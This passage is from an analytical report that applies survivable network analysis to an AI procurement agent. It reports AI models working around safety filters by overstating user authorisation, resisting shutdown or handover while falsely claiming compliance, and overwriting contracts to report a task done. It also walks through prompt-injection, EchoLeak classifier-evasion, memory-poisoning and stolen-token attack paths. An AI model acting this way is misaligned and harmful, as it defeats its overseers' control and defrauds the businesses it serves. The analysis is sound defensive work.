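which gives 0.7% for ten attempts and about 1.0% for 15, just as in the table. Continuing the calculation to 1,000 attempts gives roughly 50%. That is probably too high, since the chance varies between scenarios and some may resist every attack in the set. But 1,000 attempts are cheap. Anthropic itself points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that falls for it.

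Attack success also varies by kind of agent, which the average does not show. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. Results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied far more. VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it controlled a computer through a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards reduced the last figure only to 57.1%. A company that moved this model from the coding environment to the graphical interface would have lost most of its protection.

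Scores also depend on the list of attacks. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Opus 5 at its release had a 2.0% failure rate after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The Fable 5.1 card reports 4.8% for the same model, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added. Some test conditions also changed, but the larger set of attacks is the most likely explanation. Repeating a test shows progress only if the test stays the same, but an unchanged test gradually stops resembling what attackers do.

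Anthropic reports results only for models that contestants had not targeted in the competitions. Contestants tailor attacks to the models they target, so including those models would make the comparison unfair. The 1.0% figure therefore measures how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks developed against other models. An attacker who studied Fable 5.1 and adapted to its defences might succeed more often.

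Prompt injection is also only one way to misuse an agent. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Anthropic found that it accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does, even though the injection score improved. This would matter to a finance department, because fraudsters often pose as a supplier or a director.

### Who controls what

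People on the two sides of this argument often have different jobs. A developer trains the model and chooses which attacks to train it against, but doesn't know which of its customers' agents pay invoices and cannot remove a permission from a customer's bank portal. A deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, usually cannot retrain the model, but it chooses which model to use, connects the tools, grants the permissions and decides what staff will do if they have to switch the agent off.

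Most deployers should start with the mission, because it guides the decisions they can make, and treat the model's robustness as one criterion when they choose a supplier. A developer with thousands of customers can just as sensibly start with the model, but it still needs some idea of which losses its customers could not tolerate. The Gray Swan scenarios reflect such a judgement, since they concentrate on irreversible harm.

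The two overlap in practice. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, comes with checks on incoming content and a filter that blocks dangerous tool calls, so the developer has already made some of the deployer's decisions. A company that builds its own agent on the same model may have to provide its own equivalents. Anthropic also controls which model answers. In the Gray Swan test, its filters for risky requests sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was just as resistant to the attacks, but a deployer who had tested only Fable 5.1 would not have known that.

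Deployers also cannot assume that the model will stay within their controls. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model, trying to finish the user's task, worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Permissions therefore protect a deployer best when the bank or the database enforces them, outside the agent's reach.

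Sometimes a third party controls the surroundings. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models that reached the internet from another organisation's test environment, or while working with it, and broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic could retrain the models but did not run that environment, and the three victims controlled neither.

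The division of control also leaves open how much authority an agent should get for a good score. Since attackers never succeeded against Fable 5.1 in the tool-calling scenarios, a finance director might reasonably ask why the invoice agent still needs approval for large payments. Someone who starts with the model would raise the limit on unapproved payments as the scores improve. Someone who starts with the mission would base the limit on the largest loss the company could absorb, and would not change it solely because of a test against attacks written for different models. The deployer has to make this decision, and needs to know which payments must not be missed or sent to the wrong account to make it well.

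## Finding the essential services of an agent deployment

In steps 1 and 2 of survivable network analysis, a deployer works out which of an agent's services the organisation cannot do without. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to apply these steps, or any other part of the method, to an AI agent. Searches of research preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found none.

Some recent work comes close. *ASTRIDE* (2025) starts from an architecture diagram rather than the services that matter most. AI models read the diagram and list threats to the agent using STRIDE, an older threat checklist, with a new category for attacks specific to agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) is closer to the SEI's approach. Analysts break a workflow into dependencies and check whether any agent is the only one performing a critical function. *Agentic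 AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) includes a security roadmap for companies. One task for the first 30 days is to identify the minimum operations a company could keep going without its email, file storage, login system or business-management software. This is much like step 2, but for the whole company rather than an agent.

### A procurement agent

In their May 2026 guidance, ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies describe an organisation that lets an agent handle purchase approvals and write to suppliers on its own. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at the start. The worked example adapts that scenario and adds a delivery scheduler that an outside company runs, an idea from another of the agencies' scenarios. The example's company, components and figures are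 all invented.

The mission is to keep the company supplied and to pay suppliers the right amount on time. The architecture has ten components:

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| M, model | Reads text and proposes the next action |
| P, instructions | Define the agent's role and limits |
| K, memory | Keeps notes on suppliers from earlier tasks |
| E, email | Receives invoices and questions, sends replies |
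| C, contract repository | Stores signed contracts with their prices and terms |
| V, supplier records | Store names, addresses and bank details |
| S, third-party scheduler | Books delivery slots at the warehouse |
| Y, payment tool | Releases payments through the bank |
| T, credential service | Supplies the keys that the agent's tools need |
| L, log | Records what the agent read and did |

The letters E, C and T name components here, not the sets in the softspot formula. The agent's four services are paying approved invoices, renewing contracts, answering suppliers and scheduling deliveries. An invoice counts as approved if it matches a contract the company has signed.

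In the agencies' version, other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. The example leaves out those agents to give the system the clear boundaries that the SEI asks for. A real company would have to look for them, because an essential service may depend on one that seems minor.

### What deployed agents do and what they can reach

Most agents in use today do something other than buying. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents. Software engineering accounted for almost half, while finance, sales and customer service each made up a few percent at most. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified each call individually, and the data cover only one developer's models, in early 2026 or before. Anthropic often could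 not tell whether an action such as a financial trade was real or simulated.

Companies outside the software industry seem cautious about letting agents act. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm surveyed limited its agents to looking things up, as did 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms. An agent that releases payments would be unusual in these industries.

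The tools for such an agent are spreading quickly, though. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 public tools built for agents. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of tool packages that can make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 in just over a year. Stein cautions that downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out. That would explain how the tools can spread while most wholesalers and retailers still don't let agents use them.

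A company that connects an agent to its email, procurement, accounting and payment systems risks putting under one identity duties that financial controls have kept apart for decades, according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026). The six agencies would restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now, which rules out the example as it stands, although the company in their scenario had deployed its agent anyway.

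### Choosing the essential service

The tests are the ones that Ellison and colleagues applied to Sentinel: what happens if a service stops, how long it can wait and what alternative exists. For the procurement agent, the answers might look like this:

| Service | If it stops | Longest tolerable outage | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay approved invoices | Late fees, then suppliers stop delivering | 2 working days | Staff pay by hand, but can't keep up |
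| Renew contracts | A contract may lapse | 20 working days | Buyers extend the few urgent contracts by letter |
| Answer suppliers | Complaints and repeated emails | 5 working days | Suppliers phone a buyer |
| Schedule deliveries | Queues at the warehouse | 5 working days | Lorries keep last week's slots |

Paying invoices is the only essential service. The consequences of an interruption are serious, the tolerable delay is short and the alternative covers only part of the work. The two-day limit comes from the company's habit of paying each invoice two working days before it is due, so an outage within that margin makes no payment late.

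The tests can produce different rankings. A lapsed contract might cost the company more than a week of late fees would, so renewals would rank first on consequences alone. They rank lower because they can wait and because few contracts are urgent at any one time. An analyst who considered only consequences would probably call all four services essential.

Which services are essential also depends on how long an outage lasts. Mead and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Reserve, which could cope with losing one of its three main computer centres by moving essential work to the others and dropping less essential work. This worked only for a limited time, because the dropped work became more critical the longer it waited. Similarly, contract renewals become essential after about 20 working days. Ellison and colleagues allow for this by letting analysts sort services into classes by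 criticality instead of just marking them essential or non-essential.

### The essential asset and the trace

The essential asset is the suppliers' bank details in V. If someone changes an account number there, the next payment goes to the wrong person, and the company may be unable to get it back. The company could recover lost contracts from suppliers' copies, ask suppliers to resend emails, and do without the agent's memory.

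Sentinel's treatment plans had to stay both accurate and confidential. For the bank details, accuracy matters far more than confidentiality, since suppliers print their account numbers on every invoice. Anyone can forge an invoice, so the agent must never take the account number from it and must always look it up in V.

To find the essential components, the analysts follow one invoice through the system:

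1. The invoice arrives in the email account, E.
2. The software around the model combines it with the instructions, P, and passes the text to the model, M.
3. The model calls for the supplier's contract from C and compares the price and quantity with the invoice.
4. It looks up the supplier's account number in V.
5. It calls the payment tool, Y, with the amount and the account number.
6. The payment tool gets the bank key from the credential service, T, and releases the money.

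The trace therefore gives

*essential components = {E, M, P, C, V, Y, T}*

The model may take these steps in a different order on another run, a difficulty that Sentinel's ordinary software did not pose.

This step removes only the memory, the scheduler and the log from the analysis, leaving seven of the ten components. In Sentinel, the same step narrowed the analysis considerably. The model and its instructions would be on the trace of any service the agent provides, so choosing a different essential service would not remove them.

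A component can also affect a payment without being necessary for it. The agent can pay an invoice with an empty memory, so K is not essential. But if the software adds old notes to the text that the model reads, a false note about a supplier could lead to a wrong payment. The log is not essential either, because money can leave the account without a record, but staff would need the record to find out where it went.

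### Paying the invoice without the agent

When an agent pays invoices, the essential service is paying them, not running the agent. Mead and colleagues accept that a computer's role may shrink or disappear for a while. Their examples are a company that sends faxes by hand when its computers can't exchange orders, and a parts store that goes back to using red lines painted on its bins to show when to reorder.

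Someone could object that a manual route proves the opposite. If staff can pay invoices by hand, then an alternative exists, and by the SEI's own test the service isn't essential. That would be a fair reading if the manual route were independent of the system. However, a clerk who pays by hand still opens the invoice in E, checks the contract in C and copies the account number from V. Let H stand for staff who can make payments and B for the bank's own website. The company can pay an invoice if

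*E ∧ C ∧ V ∧ [(M ∧ P ∧ Y ∧ T) ∨ (H ∧ B)]*

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". With a working manual route, the company can lose the model, its instructions, the payment tool and the credential service and still pay its suppliers. It cannot lose the email, the contracts or the supplier records. If the account number in V is wrong, the clerk will send the money to the same thief as the agent would. Calling the service non-essential would take V off the list of things to protect, so it is safer to keep the service on the list and treat manual payment as one way for it to survive.

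How long the manual route lasts depends on the number of staff. Suppose *a* invoices need paying each day, staff can pay *h* of them by hand, and the company normally pays *d* working days early. If staff start at once and pay the oldest invoices first, the backlog grows by *a − h* a day, and payments become late when it reaches *a × d*. So

*working days until the first late payment = a × d / (a − h)*

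With 60 invoices a day, a two-day margin and no manual payments, the company can go two days without the agent before a payment is late. If staff can pay 40 invoices a day, two-thirds of the agent's work, the company can go six days, which is longer than a working week.

Staff also have to be able to take the work away from the agent. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in simulated scenarios where a person handed an agent a decision about itself, such as accepting shutdown or passing its work to a replacement. The agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of runs, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 43% of those runs, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, but the tool log showed that it had not taken the step it promised or claimed. The scenarios included pressures that encourage such behaviour,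 so the rates are probably higher than an accounts department would see. A company can avoid the problem by cutting off the agent's access at the bank and keeping its own list of unpaid invoices, instead of asking the agent to hand over the work.

### Assistants without a list of services

The SEI's analysts took Sentinel's six usage scenarios from its requirements documents. The procurement agent's four services are nearly as easy to identify, but many agents are general assistants with a browser, an email account and access to shared files. These agents do whatever staff ask, so nobody has written down their services.

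Stein found that general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the 16 months. Stein acknowledges that counting tools does not show what agents do with them. This is also a problem for an analyst identifying essential services, because an assistant can use the same browser to read the news and to log in to the company's bank.

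A list of the assistant's permissions is not a much better guide to its essential services. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combined interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners, found that people granted permissions by rules of thumb, such as how risky or familiar a task seemed, without fully assessing what the agent was about to do. Permissions granted this way show what someone once found acceptable, but they don't identify what the organisation depends on.

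Analysts can also start from business processes. Mead and colleagues gave clients a table that mapped these to essential services. For an open-ended assistant, a company could list processes such as payroll, tax returns and paying suppliers, then ask the people responsible for each whether they now use the assistant for it. The assistant's log would help to check their answers, though a month of entries could miss a task that comes up once a quarter.

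The list would also need regular updates. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. If office staff behave similarly, an assistant that at first only drafts payments may be sending them a few months later without anyone having decided to allow this.

### Correct judgement as an essential property

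Mead and colleagues define the essential properties of an essential service as specified levels of qualities such as integrity, confidentiality and performance, and they want analysts to set a minimum for each. Some minimums are easy to set for the procurement agent. It must pay within two working days of the usual date, and the account number must match V exactly. But the company also needs the agent to judge correctly whether to pay at all, and a minimum for that is harder to set.

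*CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as office colleagues, shows that an agent can be competent at a task and still fail its organisational requirements. Agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks but only 69.7% of the organisational ones, such as whether they respected whose decision something was. In one run, an agent rebuilt an advertising schedule and told everyone about it, but offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. On tasks with both kinds of check, the strongest agents passed every technical check in 79.0% of their failed runs.

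The procurement agent could fail in the same way. A supplier writes that a buyer agreed by phone to a higher price, and the agent pays the new price on time and into the right account. The payment satisfies every property that has a clear minimum, but the agent should not have accepted the increase.

A company could require the agent to decide 99% of invoices correctly, which at 60 a day would allow three wrong decisions a week. The company would hardly notice three duplicate payments that suppliers refund, but a single payment for a machine that never arrived could wipe out a month's profit. Someone would also have to know the right answer for each invoice, and two accountants may disagree about an ambiguous contract.

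The company can turn part of this judgement into rules, for example that no payment may exceed the contract price. The rest, such as whether a supplier did the work, has no obvious unit of measurement, whereas Sentinel's analysts knew that their missing numbers would be in seconds or minutes.

### When staff have lost the skill

The manual route works only if people can still use it. Mead and colleagues' parts store could briefly go back to its old system because the staff presumably remembered what the red lines meant. After two years of using an agent, a company may have clerks who have never matched an invoice to a contract or who no longer have a login for the bank's website.

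Evidence on this is indirect. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) draws on interviews at 12 companies, where participants feared losing awareness of their own code as AI produced it faster than people could review it. Most of these companies gave agents only narrow tasks, and people still checked the results. If programmers worry under those conditions, accounts staff who hand over a whole process have more reason to worry. However, this is evidence of fear rather than of measured loss, and invoices are simpler than software.

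In the example, if staff are out of practice and can pay only 15 invoices a day instead of 40, the first late payment comes after less than three working days instead of six. If nobody has a bank login, it comes after two, the same as with no manual route. The company could measure the real daily figure by switching the agent off for a day and counting the invoices staff pay.

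## Tracing attacks through an agent's tools and permissions

An invoice passes through seven of the procurement agent's ten components. In step 3, analysts choose a few realistic intrusions and trace each through the same architecture to see what it could damage. Mead and colleagues could draw on records of earlier break-ins. Anyone analysing an agent has to find realistic attacks elsewhere, but one of the SEI's attack patterns is still a good starting point.

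### From macros to hidden instructions

The application-content pattern, in which well-formed data causes the damage, comes closest to prompt injection. In Mead and colleagues' example of an email virus, the attacker learns the staff's email addresses, mail program and virus scanners, then sends a macro that might delete files, capture passwords or mail out the user's recent messages. Someone planning a prompt injection could prepare the same way and aim for the same damage.

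The SEI's remark that one person's data is another's program comes from its advice on "active content", meaning documents and web pages that carry code. Mead and colleagues suggested policies that ranged from screening all such content to banning some kinds outright. A company could do this in 2000 because it could tell active content from the rest. It could check whether a Word file contained a macro, for example, and staff could read the document with macros turned off. For a language model, any sentence may work as an instruction, so a company could not ban all text capable of influencing its procurement agent without also banning invoices.

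Injected text is also less predictable than a macro, because the model may ignore it on one run and follow it on the next. But it requires less knowledge from the attacker. Someone writing a macro has to specify which files to steal, whereas someone injecting text can ask for whatever is most sensitive and leave the model to find it.

Even for macros, Mead and colleagues did not expect screening to stop everything, because a new virus could arrive before the scanner's next update.

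### Where to find realistic attacks now

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. EC-Council, which trains security professionals, counts 170 techniques and 57 case studies in it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that banks, security companies and other firms recently helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. A filter separates mature techniques from emerging ones.

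MITRE (2026) has also used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and to look for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. The map can help a team choose intrusions, but it cannot replace step 2 because it doesn't show what the company depends on.

OWASP, an open community of security specialists, published a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) matches six of the ten risks to known cases. A team can use the list to check that it has not overlooked a whole kind of risk. But an entry such as "cascading failures" is too general to trace, so the team has to write the scenario itself.

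The broadest research review is *Agents of Chaos* by Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026). They screened 186 papers, security advisories and incident reports from before a July 2026 cutoff and kept 98. From these they extracted 284 distinct attacks. They did not count the same attack twice because of different wording, a different target model or a different aim. Instructions hidden in a web page and instructions hidden in an email can therefore count as one attack. They then sorted the attacks into eight classes by the mechanism that makes each one work:

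| Class | Attacks | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and their interfaces | 70 | A tool's description or behaviour misleads the agent |
| Prompt injection | 57 | The model treats outside text as instructions |
| Skills and supply chain | 51 | A reused package or add-on contains the attack |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | False content waits in stored notes or documents |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | The model's output becomes a command that a computer runs |
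| Backdoors | 19 | Hidden behaviour waits for a trigger |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | One agent passes harmful output to another |
| Goal and planning manipulation | 11 | Steps that look valid add up to a harmful task |

These numbers are much weaker evidence than they appear to be. CERT's knowledge base draws on experience with actual break-ins, whereas the review mixes attacks seen in use with laboratory demonstrations and theoretical proposals. Truong-Le and colleagues say that the frequencies reflect what researchers write about, not what happens most often. The total also depends on how the coders separate one attack from another. Before reconciling their lists, the review's two coders had found 280 and 251 attacks, but only 164 of the 367 different entries appeared on both.

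This matters less for step 3 than for an estimate of risk. The SEI asked for a representative set of intrusions, and two attacks that damage the same components have the same effect on the list of softspots. An analyst can use the classes to find attacks that take different routes through the system, then write one scenario for each route. The five scenarios for the procurement agent, I1 to I5, follow this approach.

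### I1: an invoice that changes the bank details

A fraudster copies a genuine invoice from one of the company's suppliers and adds a line saying that the supplier has changed banks and that whoever processes the invoice should update the supplier's records before paying.

1. The invoice arrives in the email account, E.
2. The model, M, reads it and treats the added line as part of the task.
3. M changes the supplier's account number in the supplier records, V.
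4. M looks up the number in V, as its instructions require, and calls the payment tool, Y, which pays the fraudster.

The agent follows a rule never to take an account number directly from an invoice, but the rule fails because the agent can edit the records it is supposed to check. The false number also stays in those records, so every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account.

In these scenarios, a component counts as damaged if the intrusion puts false content into it, alters or steals what it holds, or makes it produce a wrong result. I1 therefore damages {E, M, V, Y}. The contracts and the credential service also take part in the payment, but they behave as they would for any invoice and the attacker gains no control over them.

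In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email and files to answer questions. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*, the attacker only had to send the employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software tried to load the image, and this request sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

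The attack got past all the defences Microsoft had put along this path, including a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved sites for images. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, writes that the attacker addressed the email's instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, which was enough to get them past the classifier. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged one to fetch data for it, much as a user at Tymshare once did with Hardy's compiler.

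EchoLeak also supports the SEI's practice of tracing whole scenarios. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) imagines a team reviewing a similar assistant one component at a time. The mailbox has access controls, the retrieval system filters its inputs, and the tools check permissions. Each component passes the review, but an attack like EchoLeak still gets through because it uses each one roughly as its designers intended. A team that traces the email from the inbox to the outgoing request is more likely to notice the problem.

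EchoLeak is limited evidence for I1. Aim Labs demonstrated the attack, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the details became public, and said that no customers had been affected. The case shows that such an attack was possible against a widely used product, but not that criminals had carried one out. The attack also only leaked information, since Copilot could not send an email on its own. In I1, the step from reading a hostile message to changing a record and paying depends on the procurement agent's wider permissions.

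### I2: a compromised scheduler

In I2, the hostile text comes from a tool the company has chosen to trust. An intruder breaks into the outside company that runs the delivery scheduler, S. The next time the agent books a slot, the intruder uses the scheduler's reply to announce a new delivery surcharge, ask the agent to add it to the supplier's contract, and give an account for the payment. M edits the contract in the repository, C, so the surcharge counts as approved. It then calls Y with the account number from the reply.

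The damaged components are {S, M, C, Y}. The scheduler has no permission to edit contracts or release money, but the intruder uses both permissions through the agent. The attack does not touch V. The agent's instructions are to look up account numbers in V, but the payment tool accepts any number the model gives it, so a company that had locked V after reading I1 would still lose the money.

Mead and colleagues foresaw the start of this attack when they described an "intermediate" attacker, patient and fairly skilled, who may begin by compromising a trusted external system. With an agent, a plausible sentence in a booking reply may be enough to continue the attack from there, whereas in 2000 the intruder would have needed a further weakness in the company's own software.

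A careful check when the company first connects the scheduler would not rule this out. Truong-Le and colleagues describe tools that behave well during inspection and change after deployment. In 18 of the attacks they review, the hostile content is in a tool's output or in a resource the tool supplies, and it takes effect as soon as the agent processes it.

### I3: a note planted weeks earlier

The agent's memory, K, contains a false note that one supplier is changing banks and that its account number should change when the next invoice arrives. Six weeks later, the supplier sends a genuine invoice. The agent retrieves the note, changes V and pays the fraudster through Y. The result is the same as in I1, but the damaged components are {K, M, V, Y}.

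The attacker might have planted the note through an email, a contract attachment or a reply from the scheduler. These routes would add E, C or S, respectively, to this trace, but all three are already on the list of compromisable components because of I1 and I2.

The SEI's analysts traced each Sentinel intrusion as one continuous sequence. For I3, they would also have to record when each step happens. With the day as a subscript, the two bank-detail scenarios look like this:

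*I1: E₀ → M₀ → V₀ → Y₀*

*I3: K₀ → K₄₂ → M₄₂ → V₄₂ → Y₄₂*

Examining only one day of I3 does not reveal the whole attack, because the note on day 0 does no harm that day, and the invoice on day 42 has nothing wrong with it even though the payment is wrong.

The gap depends on how often the agent has a reason to retrieve the note. If a share *q* of all invoices comes from the supplier in question, and they arrive at random, the average gap is *1/q* invoices. For a supplier that sends one invoice in 1,800, at 60 invoices a day, that is 30 working days, or about six weeks. With a gap that long, a company that deletes its log after 30 days has no record of where the note came from by the time the money is lost.

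Truong-Le and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, and I3 passes through all of them. The attacker inserts the false note. The agent later comes across it, which they call exposure and selection. The model interprets the note as the company's own information and plans accordingly, and the agent carries out the plan by changing the record and paying. The next stage, persistence, is easy to overlook. Even if staff correct the account number in V, the note is still in K, and the agent may change the number again when the next invoice arrives. The last stage, detection and recovery, therefore has to include the memory as well as the supplier records.

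Delays like this are common in attacks on memory and retrieval but rare in prompt injections. In the review, 31 of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval take effect when the agent later recalls the content, while 52 of the 57 prompt injections work as soon as the agent processes the hostile text. All 19 backdoors activate only on a trigger, partly because of how the review defines a backdoor. Testers who show the agent a hostile text and monitor only that session will miss most memory attacks, however many attempts they allow.

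Research on agents often leaves out time as well. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) classify threats from 66 studies by the part of the system affected, the boundary the attack crosses, the security property it violates and the type of agent tested. They state that their scheme does not record the order of events. In a closer look at 22 studies that ran attacks and released their materials, they found less work on persistent and long-running threats than on attacks through prompts, memory and tools.

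The SEI's formula also leaves out dates, so the set {K, M, V, Y} would be the same if everything had happened in one afternoon. Analysts can list the components that could be compromised without dates, but they need them to work out how anyone would notice the attack or undo it.

### I4: a stolen token

An attacker obtains the bank key from the credential service, T, and uses it to release payments through Y. The damaged components are {T, Y}. The attacker doesn't have to persuade the model of anything, so the model's resistance to prompt injection makes no difference. The agent's log may not show the payments, because the agent didn't release them.

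Unlike EchoLeak, the closest real case involved criminals and many victims. Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, connects to companies' customer databases using tokens, digital keys that let one service act on a customer's account with another. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that hackers had used stolen Drift tokens to take data from companies' accounts with Salesforce, a customer database provider. The thefts ran from at least 8 to 18 August 2025, and Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). Two days after their first report, Larsen and colleagues warned that the hackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

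The break-in had begun months earlier. The Record reports that the security company Mandiant traced it to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies store program code. The intruder had access to that account from March to June, studied Salesloft's and Drift's systems, and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. CyberScoop pointed out at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or moved from there to the tokens.

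SecurityWeek reports that Salesloft maintained the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. That seems right about the chat agent's model, which plays no part in any of these accounts. It is harder to accept for the product as a whole, because the hackers took the tokens from Drift's own cloud environment.

The thieves took data rather than money, and a bank may check more than a token before it releases a payment. But the case shows that attackers can use an agent's authority on a large scale without interacting with its model. It also shows that a trace may have to begin far outside a company's own systems. A customer who followed the SEI's advice to know every connection would have listed Drift, but probably no customer had listed the code repository of Drift's owner.

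### I5: contracts overwritten without an attacker

A buyer asks the agent to renew 30 contracts by Friday. The repository rejects the new versions because the old ones are still in force. The agent has permission to edit contracts, so it overwrites the old terms with the new ones and reports that it has finished. The next week, genuine invoices arrive for goods delivered at the old prices. They no longer match any contract in C, and the agent refuses to pay them.

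The damaged components are {M, C}. Nobody has stolen anything and every account number is correct, but the company has stopped paying some of its suppliers, and paying suppliers is the one service it had identified as essential.

A catalogue of attacks is a poor source of scenarios like this one. Truong-Le and colleagues deliberately exclude ordinary model errors, so a team that took all its scenarios from their review would miss I5. OWASP's list does have an entry for "rogue agents", which cites an incident at the coding company Replit. Beyond that entry, the team has to ask the people who use the agent what it might do to finish a job.

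### The components an attack could damage

Together, the five scenarios cover most of the system:

| Scenario | Gap between planting and harm | Damaged components | Closest catalogue entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1, false invoice | None | E, M, V, Y | Prompt injection |
| I2, compromised scheduler | None once the reply arrives | S, M, C, Y | Attacks through tools |
| I3, false memory | Six weeks | K, M, V, Y | Memory poisoning |
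| I4, stolen token | Whenever the thief chooses | T, Y | Identity and privilege abuse (OWASP) |
| I5, overwritten contracts | Nothing planted | M, C | Rogue agents (OWASP) |

The compromisable components are the union of the five sets:

*compromisable components = {E, M, V, Y, S, C, K, T}*

The model appears in four of the five scenarios. So does the payment tool, which gets much less attention from people who test models.

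Only the instructions, P, and the log, L, are missing from the union, and their absence reflects the choice of scenarios more than their safety. A thief who altered the log to hide the theft in I4 would add L. One of the backdoors that Truong-Le and colleagues describe, hidden in an agent's policies and templates, could add P. Five intrusions were enough for Sentinel and are enough here to show how the tracing works. A company with a real agent should try at least one scenario against each component that its first list leaves out before treating it as safe.

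## Finding the weak points when the model lies on every path

Step 4 begins by finding the softspots, the components that are both essential and compromisable. For the procurement agent, they are

*{E, M, P, C, V, Y, T} ∩ {E, M, V, Y, S, C, K, T} = {E, M, C, V, Y, T}*

That is six of the seven essential components. The instructions, P, are left out only because none of the five scenarios attacks them. The company learns that it should protect its email, the model, the contracts, the supplier records, the payment tool and the credential service. This is nearly everything it needs to pay an invoice, and the list gives no basis for choosing which component to protect first.

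Mead and colleagues got the same result for certain attacks, where "all essential components are thus softspots", so they had to make more general recommendations. That result was an exception in their work, but almost any attack that gets hostile text to an agent's model produces it.

### Why one email can reach everything

An intruder who took over Sentinel's reporting engine would have needed a further weakness to change a treatment plan, because the engine could only display plans. An agent's model has no such limit, since it can call every tool. Hostile text may arrive by email, in a scheduler's reply or from memory, but it always ends up in the same model, and from there it can trigger any action the agent has permission to take. If *W* is the set of components that those permissions let the agent change or operate, an injection that arrives through component *x* can reach

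*R(x) = {x, M} ∪ W*

For the procurement agent, *W* is {E, C, V, K, S, Y}, so injected text has the same reach wherever it enters. The traces of I1, I2 and I3 differ only because each attacker chose to do different damage. One well-written email could in principle do all of that damage. Analysts could trace 50 more injections without learning which component to protect first.

However, *W* depends on the agent's permissions, and the deployer chooses those.

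### Comparing permissions instead of components

A component is too coarse a unit here because it combines safe and dangerous actions. The agent avoids paying fraudsters by reading the supplier records, and a fraudster gets paid when the agent writes to them. Splitting the components into the agent's ten permissions separates the two:

| Permission | Needed to pay invoices | Used in a damaging step |
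|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | No |
| Send mail | No | No |
| Read contracts | Yes | No |
| Write contracts | No | I2, I5 |
| Read supplier records | Yes | No |
| Write supplier records | No | I1, I3 |
| Call the scheduler | No | No |
| Read memory | No | No |
| Write memory | No | No |
| Release payment | Yes | I1, I2, I3, I4 |

A damaging step here is one that changes a contract or a supplier record, or moves money. Reading a hostile email doesn't count, because it only lets the attack in. An analyst might also count a false note written to memory as damage, but that would not affect the overlap, because the agent can pay invoices without its memory.

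Paying invoices needs four permissions and the damaging steps use three, but the only one they share is releasing payments. The company can therefore withdraw the other two dangerous permissions without losing its essential service. A buyer can approve each contract renewal, which can wait up to 20 working days. A clerk can enter new bank details after phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

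Rerunning the five scenarios with the remaining eight permissions gives these results:

| Scenario | What the change stops | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| I1, false invoice | The false account number never enters V | Persuade the model to pay the number on the invoice |
| I2, compromised scheduler | The surcharge never enters a contract | Persuade the model to pay it anyway |
| I3, false memory | The false account number never enters V | Persuade the model to pay a number in the note |
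| I4, stolen token | Nothing | Release payments with the stolen key |
| I5, overwritten contracts | The whole scenario | There is no attacker, and the old terms stay in place |

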